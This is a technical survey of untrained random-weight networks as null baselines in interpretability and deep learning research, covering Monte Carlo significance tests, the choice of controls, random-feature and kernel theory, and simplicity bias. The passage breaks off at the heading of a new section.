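# Untrained neural networks as baselines in deep learning research

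## What an untrained network baseline is and what it tests

An untrained baseline is a copy of a neural network that has the same design as the original but random weights. Researchers run the same measurement on the copy and on the trained network, then compare the scores. This control helps them tell which results depend on learning and which would appear without it.

A neural network consists of simple units arranged in layers. Each unit takes numbers from the layer below, multiplies each by a weight, adds up the products and passes the sum through a fixed nonlinear function. The architecture is the number of layers, their size and the pattern of connections. Training changes the weights but not the architecture. Before training, a program sets the weights by an initialization rule, usually by drawing random numbers of a chosen scale. A number called the seed determines the draws, so two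 seeds give two different random networks. During training, the program repeatedly feeds in examples, measures the network's errors and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce them.

For each input, every layer of a network produces a pattern of unit activations, called the layer's representation of that input. To study it, a researcher might freeze the network's weights and fit a simple linear model that predicts from the representation whether a film review is favorable. Such a model is called a readout, and it is also a probe when it is used to test whether a representation carries information about some property of the input. If the probe is right 75% of the time, that doesn't show that the network has learned to recognize favorable reviews. The words alone may have given the probe enough information to reach that accuracy, and random layers might have preserved most of that information.

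Researchers can use an untrained copy of a network to measure how much of a result appears without learning. The null hypothesis, which the test tries to reject, is that a network that had learned nothing would give the same result. An untrained baseline keeps the architecture and randomizes the weights. Scientists who study other kinds of network use null models in much the same way, keeping some features of the original system and randomizing the rest. *Null models for comparing information decomposition across complex systems* warns that the comparison is only as good as the null model's resemblance to the original system.

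### The dead salmon

The error that such a control guards against is named after a neuroscience experiment. In *Neural correlates of interspecies perspective taking in the post-mortem Atlantic Salmon*, Bennett, Baird and colleagues (2009) put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations and asked it which emotion each person was feeling. They looked for places where the scanner signal differed between photographs and rest. Sixteen of the 8,064 voxels (small cubes of scanned volume) they searched passed the customary threshold of p < 0.001, and several of these formed a cluster in the fish's brain cavity.

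With 8,064 tests and a threshold of one in a thousand, about eight voxels should pass by chance. When the researchers applied standard corrections for the number of tests, no voxels passed, even at much looser thresholds. In the journal article of the same title, Bennett and colleagues also counted how many brain-imaging papers from 2008 had made such a correction in five journals. The share ranged from 60% to about 75%, depending on the journal.

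Méloux and colleagues (2025), in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, apply the idea to interpretability, the field that tries to explain how trained networks produce their outputs. They use "dead salmon" narrowly, to mean a case in which a researcher runs a complete analysis on a system known to contain no relevant mechanism and still gets an explanation. A network with random weights is such a system, and they collect cases from probing, maps of which pixels matter to an image classifier, and several other families of methods.

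The analogy is a little loose in one way that matters, because a random network, unlike the fish, does receive its input. Nothing in the photographs reached the fish's brain, so any effect found there was noise, and a correction for multiple tests removed it. A random network passes on a scrambled version of its input, which can still carry plenty of information. Méloux and colleagues make this point about their harder cases, in which an effect is large compared with chance but unremarkable compared with a randomized network, so no correction for the number of tests will catch it.

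### The test

Their remedy is a Monte Carlo test, that is, one that gets its yardstick from repeated random simulation. It goes like this:

1. Choose a statistic for how well the explanation fits. For a probe this could be its accuracy on new examples.
2. Run the method on the trained network and record the statistic.
3. Build B networks with the same architecture and independent random weights. Run the identical method on each of them, which includes fitting a new probe every time, and record the B values. Their spread is the null distribution.
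4. Count how many of these null values are at least as large as the trained network's. With b for that count, p = (1 + b) / (B + 1).

A small p means that random networks rarely do as well as the trained one. With 20 random networks, if none matches the trained network, p is 1/21, or about 0.048, just under the usual cutoff of 0.05. If one matches it, p rises to 2/21, about 0.095, and the result is no longer significant. With 100 random networks, the smallest possible p is 1/101, about 0.0099, and p stays below 0.05 if up to four of them match the trained network.

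*Permutation P-values Should Never Be Zero* (Phipson and Smyth, 2010) explains, in the context of genetics, why the formula adds 1 to both the numerator and the denominator. If the null hypothesis is true, the trained network is effectively one more random network. Its score is then equally likely to take any rank among the B + 1 scores, so the chance that it comes first is 1/(B + 1), and the chance that it comes first or second is 2/(B + 1). These are the values the formula gives when b is 0 and 1. A researcher who instead computes b/B with 20 random networks and a 5% threshold will reject the null whenever b is 0 or 1. Under a true null, that happens in 2 cases out of 21, nearly twice the intended 5%.

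The simpler fraction can also be exactly zero, which stays significant under any correction for multiple tests. Phipson and Smyth give the example of 30,000 genes with 1,000 random shuffles each: about 30 genes will get a p-value of zero even if no gene has any effect. Interpretability researchers who test thousands of units one by one have the same problem.

The guarantee on false positives holds for any B, and a small B only makes the test coarse. The B a researcher needs depends on how many tests they run. Someone who examines twelve layers separately, and divides the 0.05 cutoff by twelve to allow for it, needs at least 239 random networks before any layer can pass, though none of these networks has to be trained.

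A single untrained network is a poor baseline because results vary between seeds. *The Tangled Web They Weave* (2026) builds geometric objects called simplicial complexes from networks' representations, and compares trained networks with three untrained ones per architecture. The sizes of the untrained networks' complexes varied strongly from seed to seed. Two of the 24 untrained complexes had no structure beyond isolated points, while three reached dimension four, as high as any of the trained complexes highlighted in the comparison.

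The test above concerns only one trained network, so a general claim about what training does also requires several trained networks from independent runs.

### Kinds of control

The simplest null model is a network with fully random weights, but researchers also randomize only part of the system, or something other than the weights. What they can conclude depends on which part they leave unchanged.

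| Control | How to build it | Question for the researcher |
|---|---|---|
| Fresh initialization | Draw all weights by the initialization rule, or load the weights saved before the first training step | Does the result need training at all? |
| Re-randomized network, matched in scale | Replace each trained weight matrix with random numbers of the same mean and variance | Does the result need the learned pattern of weights, or only their size? |
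| Trained embeddings, random layers | Keep the table that turns words into vectors and randomize everything after it | Is the information already in the word vectors? |
| One layer randomized | Replace the weights of a single layer and keep the others | Does the result depend on what this layer learned? |
| Partly trained checkpoint | Load weights saved during training | At what point in training does the result appear? |
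| Shuffled labels | Scramble the answers in the training examples of the network or of the probe | Does the result need the true link between inputs and answers? |
| Random inputs | Keep the trained weights and feed in noise | Does the result need the structure of real data? |

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, built several of these from the same family of language models, Pythia, whose developers have published the weights from before the first training step. Training changes the overall size of the weights as well as their pattern, and on several measures the re-randomized networks, which keep the trained size, came closer to the trained network than the fresh initialization did. Comparing a trained network with its own initialization, the most obvious control, can therefore mislead, because part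 of the gap may come from the overall size of the weights. For the random-input control, Heap and colleagues gave each word a new noise vector every time it appeared, so the network received no consistent input for any word.

Researchers can randomize one layer of a trained network either by giving it new random weights or by restoring the random weights it started with. *Are All Layers Created Equal?* (Zhang, Bengio and Singer, 2019) tested both methods on a small network trained to recognize handwritten digits. Giving any one layer new random weights reduced accuracy to the level of guessing, but the network tolerated having the starting weights restored in any layer except the first. Both sets of weights are random and untrained, so the results presumably differ because the rest of the network had adapted to the starting weights during training.

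*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) used other variants, randomizing all weights at once, layers cumulatively in a cascade, and individual layers separately. *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024) adds the option of shuffling the trained weights within a layer, which keeps their values but destroys their arrangement.

"Shuffled labels" can refer to two different procedures. In the data randomization test of Adebayo and colleagues, researchers train a whole network on shuffled labels, so the network still learns something, even if it only memorizes them. In the classical permutation test, they leave the network as it is and shuffle only the labels used for the probe. The permutation test can be far too easy to pass. *PhysSAE* (2026) reports that in networks trained on physics equations, every smooth concept beats a shuffled version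 of itself, so its nulls include untrained networks.

The choice of control can change whether a result is significant. In *What Topological and Geometric Structure Do Biological Foundation Models Learn?*, Kendiukhov (2026) had an AI agent test 141 hypotheses about geometric structure inside models of gene activity. About 27 were positive when each was tested against its main null, and fewer than 15 were positive against the strictest combination of nulls. One signal, loops in the arrangement of genes, was significant in at least 11 of 12 layers when the null shuffled the features. It was significant in none of 24 tests when the null rewired the links between neighboring genes but kept each gene's number of neighbors. Kendiukhov's nulls were not untrained networks, but anyone who picks a single control from the table faces the same problem.

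### Why an untrained network is not a chance level

A network with random weights usually scores better than chance. *Language, Not Code Abstraction* (Parra, 2026) lists what such a network already has when it is a transformer, the architecture behind current language models. A tokenizer, which has been fitted to text, splits the input into pieces. The network keeps track of word order, and its attention mechanism lets each position draw on earlier ones. The random layers compute many nonlinear combinations of this information, and a readout trained on real labels learns which combinations are useful.

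*The Signs Were Always There* (2026) looks for features in the raw activation dimensions of three language models, using a detection score where 0.50 is chance. The trained models scored 0.80 (Qwen), 0.76 (Gemma) and 0.84 (Mistral). Their untrained counterparts scored 0.61, 0.60 and 0.68, which is above chance because words with similar input vectors stay similar after passing through random weights.

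Mistral has the strongest result of the three models when compared with guessing. When the untrained score is subtracted from the trained score, Qwen comes first with an increment of 0.19, followed by Mistral with 0.17 and Gemma with 0.16. Much of Mistral's lead was present before training. These figures use only one random network per model, so by the formula above no p-value could fall below 0.5, and the small differences between increments are weak evidence.

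Méloux and colleagues point out that a random-guessing baseline doesn't separate what the network computes from what the input already contained. Switching to an untrained-network baseline considerably shrank the effects in their own probing experiments on the language models BERT and Pythia. Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Position: Don't Just "Fix it in Post"*, add that structure researchers find in a representation may come from the data or the model's processing, but some of it may exist only in the researchers' minds. When an analyst finds a convincing concept in a random network, what the model learned can at least be ruled out as the source.

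### What a tie can mean

Sometimes the trained network does no better than the untrained one. This can happen in three ways, so it is easy to draw too strong a conclusion from it.

The measure may miss what training changed. Heap and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders, small networks that break activations down into units meant to be interpretable, on trained and random language models. A popular automatic score for how well a short description fits each unit was much the same for both. But the models differed in how widely each unit's activity spread over different words. In the trained network the spread grew from layer to layer, while in the random ones units tended to respond to one word or a few.

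Alternatively, the measure may be fine, and the architecture and data may be enough to produce the result. In that case, the tie between the trained and untrained networks is a finding about the task. Méloux and colleagues suggest comparing the result with one for a property that no linear readout can get directly from the input words, on which a random network should do worse.

The remaining possibility is that the test lacked the power to detect a real difference. Parra compared how well five networks trained on English stories and three random networks predicted brain responses to language. On two of the benchmarks, every trained network beat every random one, but with only three random networks, the differences were not significant after correction for the number of tests (p = 0.145). This result does not show that the trained and random networks performed equally well.

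A large p-value can't distinguish between these cases or show that two networks are equal. *Saying 'no' with confidence* (Halsey, 2025) explains that the calculation assumes the null hypothesis is true, so it can produce evidence against the null but never for it. Researchers who want to claim that training makes no difference need another method, and *Beyond "Non-Significant" Results* (Tomek, Caldwell and Eisner, 2026) recommends equivalence testing. The researcher first sets the range of differences that count as negligible, then runs two one-sided tests, one against the possibility that the true difference lies above that range and one against the possibility that it lies below. If both tests reject, the researcher can conclude that the difference is negligible.

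An equivalence test checks whether the 90% confidence interval for the difference between trained and untrained networks fits inside the range declared negligible. If a researcher treats differences of up to two percentage points of probe accuracy as negligible, an interval from −0.8 to 1.8 points supports equivalence. An interval from −3 to 4 is inconclusive, although neither result would be significant in an ordinary test. An interval from 0.4 to 1.6 means that training helped, but by a negligible amount. Equivalence rules out testing too few networks as the cause of the tie. The measure may still be insensitive to what training changed, or the architecture alone may be sufficient for the task. The researcher needs a different measure or a harder task to settle that.

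## Theory of what networks with random weights compute

When a layer has many units with independent random weights, sums over those units are close to their expected values, which mathematicians can calculate without running the network. This makes untrained networks much easier to analyze than trained ones, and it gives some idea of when we should be surprised that an untrained network matches a trained one. Most results concern fully connected networks, in which every unit takes input from every unit of the layer below, so they apply only roughly to transformers and image networks.

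### What a random layer keeps

The usual unit in this theory is the ReLU (rectified linear unit), which outputs its weighted sum if the sum is positive and zero otherwise. For any input, about half the units in a random layer are active, and each active unit's output gives one linear equation about the input. An image of 28 by 28 pixels has 784 unknowns. If it passes through 2,000 random units, about 1,000 will be active, which gives more equations than unknowns. Anyone who knows the weights can therefore solve for the image exactly from the outputs.

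Fewer units are enough when the inputs fill only a small part of the space of possible inputs, as photographs do. *Deep Neural Networks with Random Gaussian Weights* (Giryes, Sapiro and Bronstein, 2015) proves that an algorithm can then recover the input of a random layer from its output. The error is at most proportional to the effective size of the data set divided by the square root of the number of units. The effective size grows with the number of dimensions the data occupy.

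A random layer also spreads information across its units, because each unit responds to a different random mixture of the whole input. Combined with the nonlinearity, this mixing helps a linear readout. For example, no linear function of two inputs, each 1 or −1, can compute whether they differ. But relu(x₁ − x₂) + relu(x₂ − x₁) is 0 when they agree and 2 when they differ, and a linear readout can usually compute an equivalent function from a handful of random ReLU units.

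A random layer shrinks the distances between inputs at large angles proportionally more than the distances between inputs at small angles. This slightly hinders classification, because inputs from different classes tend to lie at larger angles than inputs from the same class. Giryes and colleagues had concluded the opposite, that random layers help sort inputs by class, but Gulcu and Güngör (2019), in *Comments on "Deep Neural Networks with Random Gaussian Weights"*, found a sign error in the derivation. With the sign corrected, one layer reduces squared distances to between a quarter and a half of their original value. For inputs of equal length, the factor is close to 0.5 for nearly parallel pairs, 0.34 for pairs at right angles and 0.25 for opposite pairs.

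### Random features and the kernel they approximate

A random feature is the output of a unit whose weights are drawn from a fixed random distribution and never change. Rahimi and Recht (2007) introduced the idea in *Random Features for Large-Scale Kernel Machines* to speed up kernel methods, which predict the answer for a new input from its similarity to the training examples. The kernel k(x, x′) measures this similarity as the inner product of the feature vectors of x and x′, which are often infinitely long. Comparing every input with every training example is slow when there are many examples.

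Rahimi and Recht replaced the long feature vectors with short random ones. For a kernel that depends only on the difference between two inputs, they draw D random vectors ω from a distribution matched to the kernel and compute cos(ω·x) and sin(ω·x) for each. The expected inner product of two such feature vectors, divided by D, is the kernel value k(x, x′). For a given pair of inputs, the probability that the estimate differs from k(x, x′) by ε or more is at most 2·exp(−Dε²/2). About 1,060 random vectors therefore keep the error below 0.1 with 99% probability, whatever the dimension of the input. To guarantee a small error for all pairs in a bounded region, D has to grow roughly in proportion to the input dimension.

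The units of an ordinary random network are random features too. Cho and Saul (2009), in *Kernel Methods for Deep Learning*, worked out the kernel for several kinds of unit. For ReLU units whose weights w are independent standard Gaussian numbers, and for two inputs separated by an angle θ, it is (up to a factor of two in their definition):

E[relu(w·x) relu(w·x′)] = |x||x′| (sin θ + (π − θ) cos θ) / 2π

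If the two inputs are identical, the formula gives |x|²/2, because a random unit is active half the time. If they point in opposite directions, it gives zero, because no unit is active for both.

A linear readout with the usual penalty on large weights depends on the features only through their inner products. A readout on a wide random layer is therefore very nearly a kernel method, whose kernel depends on the architecture and initialization but not on the data. Researchers who use such readouts to compare trained and untrained representations are testing whether training improved the network's initial measure of similarity between inputs.

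### What happens with depth

Dividing the formula by its value for identical inputs gives the cosine similarity after one layer:

cos θ_new = (sin θ + (π − θ) cos θ) / π

In a very wide network without biases (constants added to each unit's sum), the same rule applies at every layer. Two inputs at right angles (cos θ = 0, sin θ = 1) have a similarity of 1/π, or about 0.32, after one layer, which corresponds to an angle of 1.247 radians. Applying the rule to that angle gives a similarity of (0.948 + 1.895 × 0.318)/π, or about 0.49, after the second layer, and the third layer raises it to 0.60. The similarity rises because ReLU outputs are never negative, so units active for both inputs add to it and no unit subtracts from it.

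| Random layers passed | Pair that starts at 0 | Pair that starts at 0.50 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.32 | 0.61 |
| 2 | 0.49 | 0.68 |
| 3 | 0.60 | 0.74 |
| 5 | 0.74 | 0.81 |
| 10 | 0.87 | 0.90 |

After ten layers, the cosine similarities of the two pairs differ by only 0.03, down from 0.50 at the input. A readout has to amplify small differences to use them, so deep random layers tend to be harder for a readout to use than shallow ones. But under this rule, the pair that starts out more similar always stays more similar. If a researcher compares representations only by ranking pairs of inputs by cosine similarity, a very wide random ReLU network of any depth will therefore get exactly the same score as the raw input.

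Networks of finite width lose the differences between inputs faster than infinitely wide ones. *Depth Degeneracy in Neural Networks* (Jakub and Nica, 2023) shows that in the infinite-width calculation, the angle between two inputs shrinks in proportion to 1/depth. At finite width, each layer also multiplies the angle by about exp(−1/n), where n is the number of units per layer, so the angle shrinks exponentially with depth. In a network with 100 layers of 100 units, this factor alone reduces the angle to about 37% of what it would otherwise be.

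The angle also varies from seed to seed, which the infinite-width calculation does not capture. For small angles, Jakub and Nica find that each layer adds a variance of about 8/n to the logarithm of sin²θ. Over 30 layers of 256 units, one of their test cases, the angle typically varies by a factor of about 1.6 in either direction. This variation is one reason a single untrained network is a poor baseline.

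Jakub and Nica also trained 45 architectures ten times each on three image datasets, for one pass through the data. Architectures with a small predicted angle at initialization tended to reach lower test accuracy. An untrained network that makes all inputs look alike is a weak baseline and may also be a bad starting point for training.

### Ordered and chaotic initializations

In a ReLU network without biases, doubling all the weights scales up the activations but does not change the angles between activation vectors. The scale of the weights matters much more for units such as tanh, an S-shaped function that levels off at −1 and 1. Poole, Lahiri and colleagues (2016) studied wide random networks of this type in *Exponential expressivity in deep neural networks through transient chaos*. Their weights have variance σ_w²/N, where N is the number of units in the layer below, and their biases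 have variance σ_b².

As an input passes through such a network, the length of its activation pattern usually settles at a fixed value within about four layers. The correlation between two inputs takes longer, typically about 20 layers, and its final value depends on a number called χ₁:

χ₁ = σ_w² × E[φ′(√q* z)²]

Here φ′ is the slope of the unit's nonlinear function, q* is the squared length per unit at which the activations settle, and z is a standard Gaussian random variable. Each layer multiplies the squared distance between two nearby inputs by χ₁. If χ₁ is below 1, the network is in the ordered phase and all inputs end up with nearly the same representation. If χ₁ is above 1, the network is in the chaotic phase and even very similar inputs drift apart. Poole and colleagues fed a circle of inputs through simulated networks in both phases. The circle contracted toward a point in the ordered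 phase, and in the chaotic phase it became a tangled curve whose curvature grew exponentially with depth.

A readout works poorly deep in either phase. In the ordered phase, different inputs produce nearly identical activations, so the readout can barely tell them apart. In the chaotic phase, two photographs of the same object in slightly different light may produce unrelated activations, so what the readout learns from one helps little with the other.

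In *Deep Information Propagation*, Schoenholz, Gilmer and colleagues (2016) calculated how quickly this happens. The correlation approaches its final value exponentially, over a characteristic number of layers ξ, which equals −1/ln χ₁ in the ordered phase. With χ₁ = 0.9, ξ is about 9.5 layers, and with χ₁ = 0.99 it is about 100. On the boundary between the phases (the edge of chaos), ξ is infinite. χ₁ also controls the error signals that travel backward through the network during training, which vanish in the ordered phase and explode in the chaotic one.

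They then trained networks of 10 to 300 layers on handwritten digits and small photographs, and found that training worked up to a depth of about 6ξ. That would be 57 layers for χ₁ = 0.9 and about 600 for χ₁ = 0.99. Dropout, which switches off random units during training, removes the critical point. Switching off just 1% of units limited the trainable depth to about 100 layers. *Criticality versus uniformity in deep neural networks* (2023) adds that starting at the edge of chaos appears to be necessary but not sufficient for the best trainability.

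The strength of an untrained baseline therefore depends on the scale of its random weights, a setting unrelated to learning. Two researchers who use the same architecture with different weight scales could measure different increments over the untrained baseline just because one random network passes its input on and the other doesn't. Weight scale may also partly explain why the re-randomized language models of Heap and colleagues, which kept the trained weight scale, behaved differently from fresh initializations. That link is speculative, because Schoenholz and colleagues derived their results for fully connected networks with bounded activations, and their framework doesn't cover ReLU units.

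### Infinitely wide networks before training

A random network computes a random function. For very wide networks, this function follows a Gaussian process, which means that the outputs for any set of inputs have a joint Gaussian distribution. The covariance between the outputs for each pair of inputs fully determines the process. This covariance is the layer-by-layer kernel from above, with a term for the biases.

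*Statistical Physics of Deep Neural Networks* (2025) derives how width affects a network with random weights. Given the activations of one layer, the weighted sums in the next layer are exactly Gaussian at any width, because the weights are Gaussian. The remaining randomness is in the table of inner products between the activation patterns for different inputs. The variance of this table shrinks in proportion to 1/width, and the table becomes fixed in the limit of infinite width.

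Two wide networks with different seeds thus compute different functions but have almost the same kernel. For any score that depends on the kernel, such as the accuracy of a penalized linear readout, the null distribution should narrow as layer width increases. Increasing the width from 100 to 4,000 units should cut its spread by a factor of about six.

The Gaussian process can also make predictions without adjusting any weights, by keeping only the random functions that agree with the training data. *Deep Neural Networks as Gaussian Processes* (2017) compared these predictions with those of trained networks on MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10 (small photographs). The Gaussian process was typically more accurate, and the trained networks approached its accuracy as they got wider. Learned features seem to have given fully connected networks little or no advantage on these two datasets.

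### Training that barely changes the features

One might expect a network to leave its random starting point behind as soon as all its weights are trained. In very wide networks this need not happen. Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler (2018), in *Neural Tangent Kernel*, showed that gradient descent on all the weights is equivalent to a kernel method whose kernel is

Θ(x, x′) = Σ_p (∂f(x)/∂θ_p) (∂f(x′)/∂θ_p)

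where f is the network's output and the sum runs over all its weights and biases θ_p. At ordinary widths this neural tangent kernel is random and changes during training. As the width goes to infinity, it converges to a fixed function at initialization and stays there throughout training, provided the weights have the right scaling. Each hidden unit's activation changes less and less as the layers get wider, because many units share the work. Their tiny changes still add up to a large change in the output.

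The network then behaves like its own linear approximation around the starting weights. This approximation is again a linear model on fixed random features, but the features are now the derivatives of the output with respect to every weight. When the network learns by least squares, its error along each principal component of the kernel shrinks as exp(−λt), where λ is the size of that component. These sizes are fixed before training begins, and they determine how quickly the network learns along each component. If one component has λ = 1 and another has λ = 0.01, by time t = 5 less than 1% of the error remains along the first and 95% remains along the second.

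Scaling up a model's output, like increasing its width, can lead to this regime. *On Lazy Training in Differentiable Programming* (2018) shows that when the output is multiplied by a large constant α, training closely follows the linear approximation. Small changes to the weights are then enough to fit the data, so the weights stay close to their initial values. The name "lazy training" comes from this paper.

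*Tensor Programs IVb* (2023), which extends the theory to adaptive training methods such as Adam, points out that pretraining is useless in the tangent kernel limit. The inner products between representations don't change during training in this limit, so fine-tuning a pretrained network gives the same result as fine-tuning one with random weights. Pretraining is clearly useful in practice, so large networks as people train them can't be close to this limit.

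*Feature Learning in Infinite-Width Neural Networks* (2020) considers other ways to take the infinite-width limit. It sorts the possible scalings of weights and learning rates into those that give a fixed kernel and those that let features change. The standard way of setting up a network gives a fixed kernel as width goes to infinity, while an alternative called the maximal update parametrization allows feature learning at any width. Word vectors show the difference, because they are useful only if training has given related words related positions. On a test of word analogies, an infinitely wide network in the tangent kernel regime had an accuracy very close to zero because its word vectors were still random, while the maximal update version did significantly better.

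*Revisiting the Neural Tangent Kernel* (2025) disputes the usual reading of such results. It argues that features do evolve in a lazily trained network if one defines them by the accumulated effect of many tiny changes rather than by the activations of single units. It also proposes a way to recover these features. Whether researchers find learned features can therefore depend on how they extract them. For example, a researcher who fits a standard probe to the hidden activations could find nothing new in a network whose outputs have changed a great deal.

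### Functions that random features cannot learn efficiently

With enough units, random features can approximate any reasonable function, but the number of units and amount of data required limit them even when the target is linear. Suppose the target is w*·x for some unknown direction w* in d dimensions, and a readout can only combine r random directions. On average, these directions capture a share r/d of the target's squared length. *On the Power and Limitations of Random Features for Understanding Neural Networks* (Yehudai and Shamir, 2019) proves that if r is at most d/2, at least a quarter of the squared error almost certainly remains. A single linear unit with trainable weights can learn w* itself.

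Their main theorem concerns a target that is only slightly more complicated, a single ReLU unit. It assumes the following:

- The input x consists of d independent standard Gaussian numbers, with d above some constant.
- The target is relu(w*·x + b*), where w* has length d³ and the bias b* is at most 6d⁴ + 1 in size.
- Each of the r random features is some function of Wx, where the rows of W are random unit vectors. The functions can be deep networks, as long as their typical output isn't itself exponentially large in d.

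There is then a bias b* for which the following holds for every w* of that length, with probability exponentially close to 1. If a readout with weights u₁, …, u_r gets the mean squared error down to 1/50, then

r × max|u_i| ≥ exp(c·d) / (200·d⁴)

for some positive constant c. Either the number of features or the size of the readout's weights must grow exponentially with the input dimension. A second version of the theorem drops the condition on W and covers features of any kind, including kernels centered on training examples, but it guarantees only that some hard w* exists.

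In their proof, Yehudai and Shamir construct a function that oscillates like a sine wave along one direction and is constant along all others. There are so many nearly perpendicular directions in d dimensions that any fixed function has an exponentially small correlation with such a wave in a typical direction. Random features are chosen without reference to the target, so they are almost useless for approximating the wave. But the wave is a sum of about 6d² ReLU units, and if random features could approximate each unit well, they could also approximate the sum. There must therefore be at least one unit that they cannot approximate well.

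By contrast, gradient-based training can learn a single ReLU unit from Gaussian inputs in reasonable time. Yehudai and Shamir cite earlier work for this result. That work mostly omits the bias term, but they don't consider the omission a real obstacle.

The theorem limits random features less than it may seem to, because it concerns extremely precise approximation. With d = 100, the weighted sum w*·x has a standard deviation of a million, while the permitted root-mean-square error is about 0.14. A probe that only has to classify inputs correctly can use a much rougher approximation. Yehudai and Shamir also prove that networks with one hidden layer can learn low-degree polynomials with a number of units that is polynomial in d, although this number grows very quickly with the degree. They prove this by showing that training does at least as well as random features.

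A network with random first-layer weights may also need more data than one whose first layer is trained. The ReLU kernel depends only on the lengths of two inputs and the angle between them, so it treats all directions alike. Suppose the target is a cubic function of 10 directions in a 1,000-dimensional space. A learner must estimate 220 cubic terms if the directions are known, but about 167 million if it treats all directions alike. A network that trains its first layer may find the 10 directions and avoid estimating most of those terms.

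The size of the advantage depends on the inputs. *When Do Neural Networks Outperform Kernel Methods?* (2020) studies a model in which the target depends on a small set of "signal" directions, and the inputs vary more along these directions than along the others. With 10,000 input dimensions, for example, there might be 100 signal directions with ten times the standard deviation of the others. The larger variation helps a kernel method because the signal directions then mostly determine the angles between inputs. But the effect is significant only if the ratio between the two standard deviations grows as a power of the input dimension. Otherwise, kernel methods and untrained networks can't favor the signal directions.

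### When trained and untrained networks should tie

The theory predicts that trained and untrained networks will score most alike when they are very wide and in the lazy regime. In the infinite-width limit, any score that depends only on inner products between hidden activations is the same before and after training. The accuracy of the networks' own outputs can still differ, because the tangent kernel includes a contribution from the lower layers that a readout on the last hidden layer lacks. Most networks that researchers probe are presumably not in the lazy regime, so lazy training alone probably doesn't explain why trained and untrained networks score alike.

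A more likely explanation is that the property being probed is easy. An untrained network should come close to a trained one if the property is a linear or low-degree function of the input, or if it depends on the directions in which the inputs vary most. The untrained network also needs a wide enough layer, and the probe needs enough training examples. The trained network should do clearly better when the property depends on a few directions in which the inputs vary little, or when it changes steeply along those few directions.

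Since random features are inefficient rather than incapable, the gap between trained and untrained networks should depend on the number of examples and the width of the random layer. A probe fitted to 1,000 examples may show a large benefit from training that mostly disappears with a million examples and a much wider random layer. Researchers can check for this by repeating the comparison at several dataset sizes and layer widths.

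Researchers who use a random network as a baseline also need to check that its deeper layers retain information about the input. If a probe does much worse on the tenth layer of an untrained network than on the first layer or the raw input, the initialization may be too ordered or too chaotic for that depth, or the network may be too narrow. The trained network's advantage over such a baseline may then reflect little more than its ability to preserve information about the input through ten layers.

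## Experiments on how much the architecture supplies before learning

A network with random weights computes some function of its input, even without a trained readout. If the functions an architecture produces at random resemble the ones people want it to learn, the architecture partly explains why trained networks handle new examples well. Some researchers have tested this by drawing random weights and studying the resulting functions, without any gradient descent. Others have used gradient descent without a training set, fitting a random network to a single damaged image.

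### Simple functions are more likely

Take a single unit with two inputs, each 1 or −1, that outputs "yes" if w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + b is positive and "no" otherwise. There are 16 possible functions from two such inputs to yes or no. If w₁, w₂ and b are independent standard Gaussian numbers, their probabilities are:

| Function | How many of this kind | Probability of each |
|---|---|---|
| Always yes, or always no | 2 | 10.8% |
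| Copy or reverse one input | 4 | 10.8% |
| "Both", "either" and their variants | 8 | 4.4% |
| "The inputs differ", "the inputs agree" | 2 | 0% |

The unit ignores both inputs whenever |b| is larger than |w₁| + |w₂|. It can compute "both" or "either" only when none of the three numbers is larger in absolute value than the other two combined, and fewer random draws satisfy that condition. The last two functions need a hidden layer.

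Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis (2018), in *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions*, sampled random networks with seven yes-or-no inputs and two hidden layers of 40 ReLU units. Seven inputs have 128 combinations, so there are 2¹²⁸ possible functions, or about 3 × 10³⁸. If all were equally likely, even ten billion random networks would almost certainly never produce the same function twice. In samples of up to ten billion networks, the r-th most common function had a probability of roughly 1/(89r), or about 1% for the most common function. If the formula holds for all possible functions, their probabilities span 39 orders of magnitude, though sampling can only confirm it for the common ones.

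The common functions were simple, in the sense that a standard compression algorithm could shorten their list of 128 outputs a great deal. Valle Pérez and colleagues compare the probabilities with a bound from algorithmic information theory:

P(f) ≤ 2^(−a·K(f) + b)

Here K(f) is the estimated complexity of the function f, and a and b are constants that don't depend on f. The bound gives the form that a bias toward simple functions would take, but it doesn't prove that a given architecture has this bias. The evidence for that comes from the sampling.

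In *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*, Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025) tested whether a bias toward simple functions helps trained networks generalize, that is, do well on examples they haven't seen. They varied the bias while keeping the architecture the same. To do this they used tanh units, whose bias weakens as the random initial weights get larger and the network enters the chaotic phase. They trained ten-layer networks on 64 of the 128 input combinations and tested them on the other 64. When the target function was simple, networks that started with large weights made far more errors than those that started with small weights. When it was very complex, all the networks did badly. A learner that picked at random among all 2⁶⁴ functions that fit the training examples did no better than guessing.

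Even the network with the largest weights gave the simplest functions about 10²⁵ times the probability of the average function. This bias was too weak to offset the number of complex functions, since the number of functions roughly doubles with each additional bit of complexity. With small weights, the probability of each function falls about as fast as the number of functions grows, so simple and complex functions get similar shares of the total probability. With large weights, it falls more slowly, so complex functions get most of the total, and gradient descent couldn't compensate for this.

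### Activation functions and scale

Not all neural networks have the simplicity bias. In *Neural Redshift*, Teney, Hartmann and colleagues (2024) sampled random networks with two inputs, computed their outputs on a grid of points and displayed them as grayscale pictures. The more complex the function a network computes, the less smooth its picture. They measured complexity by the average frequency of the waves that make up the picture, and two other measures mostly agreed.

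ReLU networks with random weights almost always computed simple functions, whatever their depth and the size of their weights. With tanh, Gaussian or sine units, the functions' complexity rose steeply with depth and weight size. Residual connections, which add a layer's input to its output, kept complexity low at any depth. Layer normalization, which rescales the activations in each layer, removed the effect of weight size. The width of the network did not affect complexity.

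Teney and colleagues also built an architecture with no bias toward any frequency by adding sine waves with random coefficients. Its random functions look like white noise. Gradient descent can train it, but they found it practically useless.

An architecture's bias toward simple functions helps only if the target function is simple too. In one task, the inputs were lists of whole numbers and the label depended on the remainder when their sum was divided by 10, 7 or 4. The smaller the divisor, the faster the label alternates as the sum grows. ReLU networks learned the training examples in every version but generalized only with the divisor 10. Some networks with other activation functions solved all three versions after the researchers tuned the scale of their activations. Others failed at every scale, so matching the network's complexity to the target's isn't sufficient.

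The bias extends to language models. The researchers initialized GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, with random weights 1,000 times, each time having it generate 100 tokens from one random token. The sequences were fairly repetitive, and changing the activation function changed how repetitive they were.

### Drawing networks until one fits

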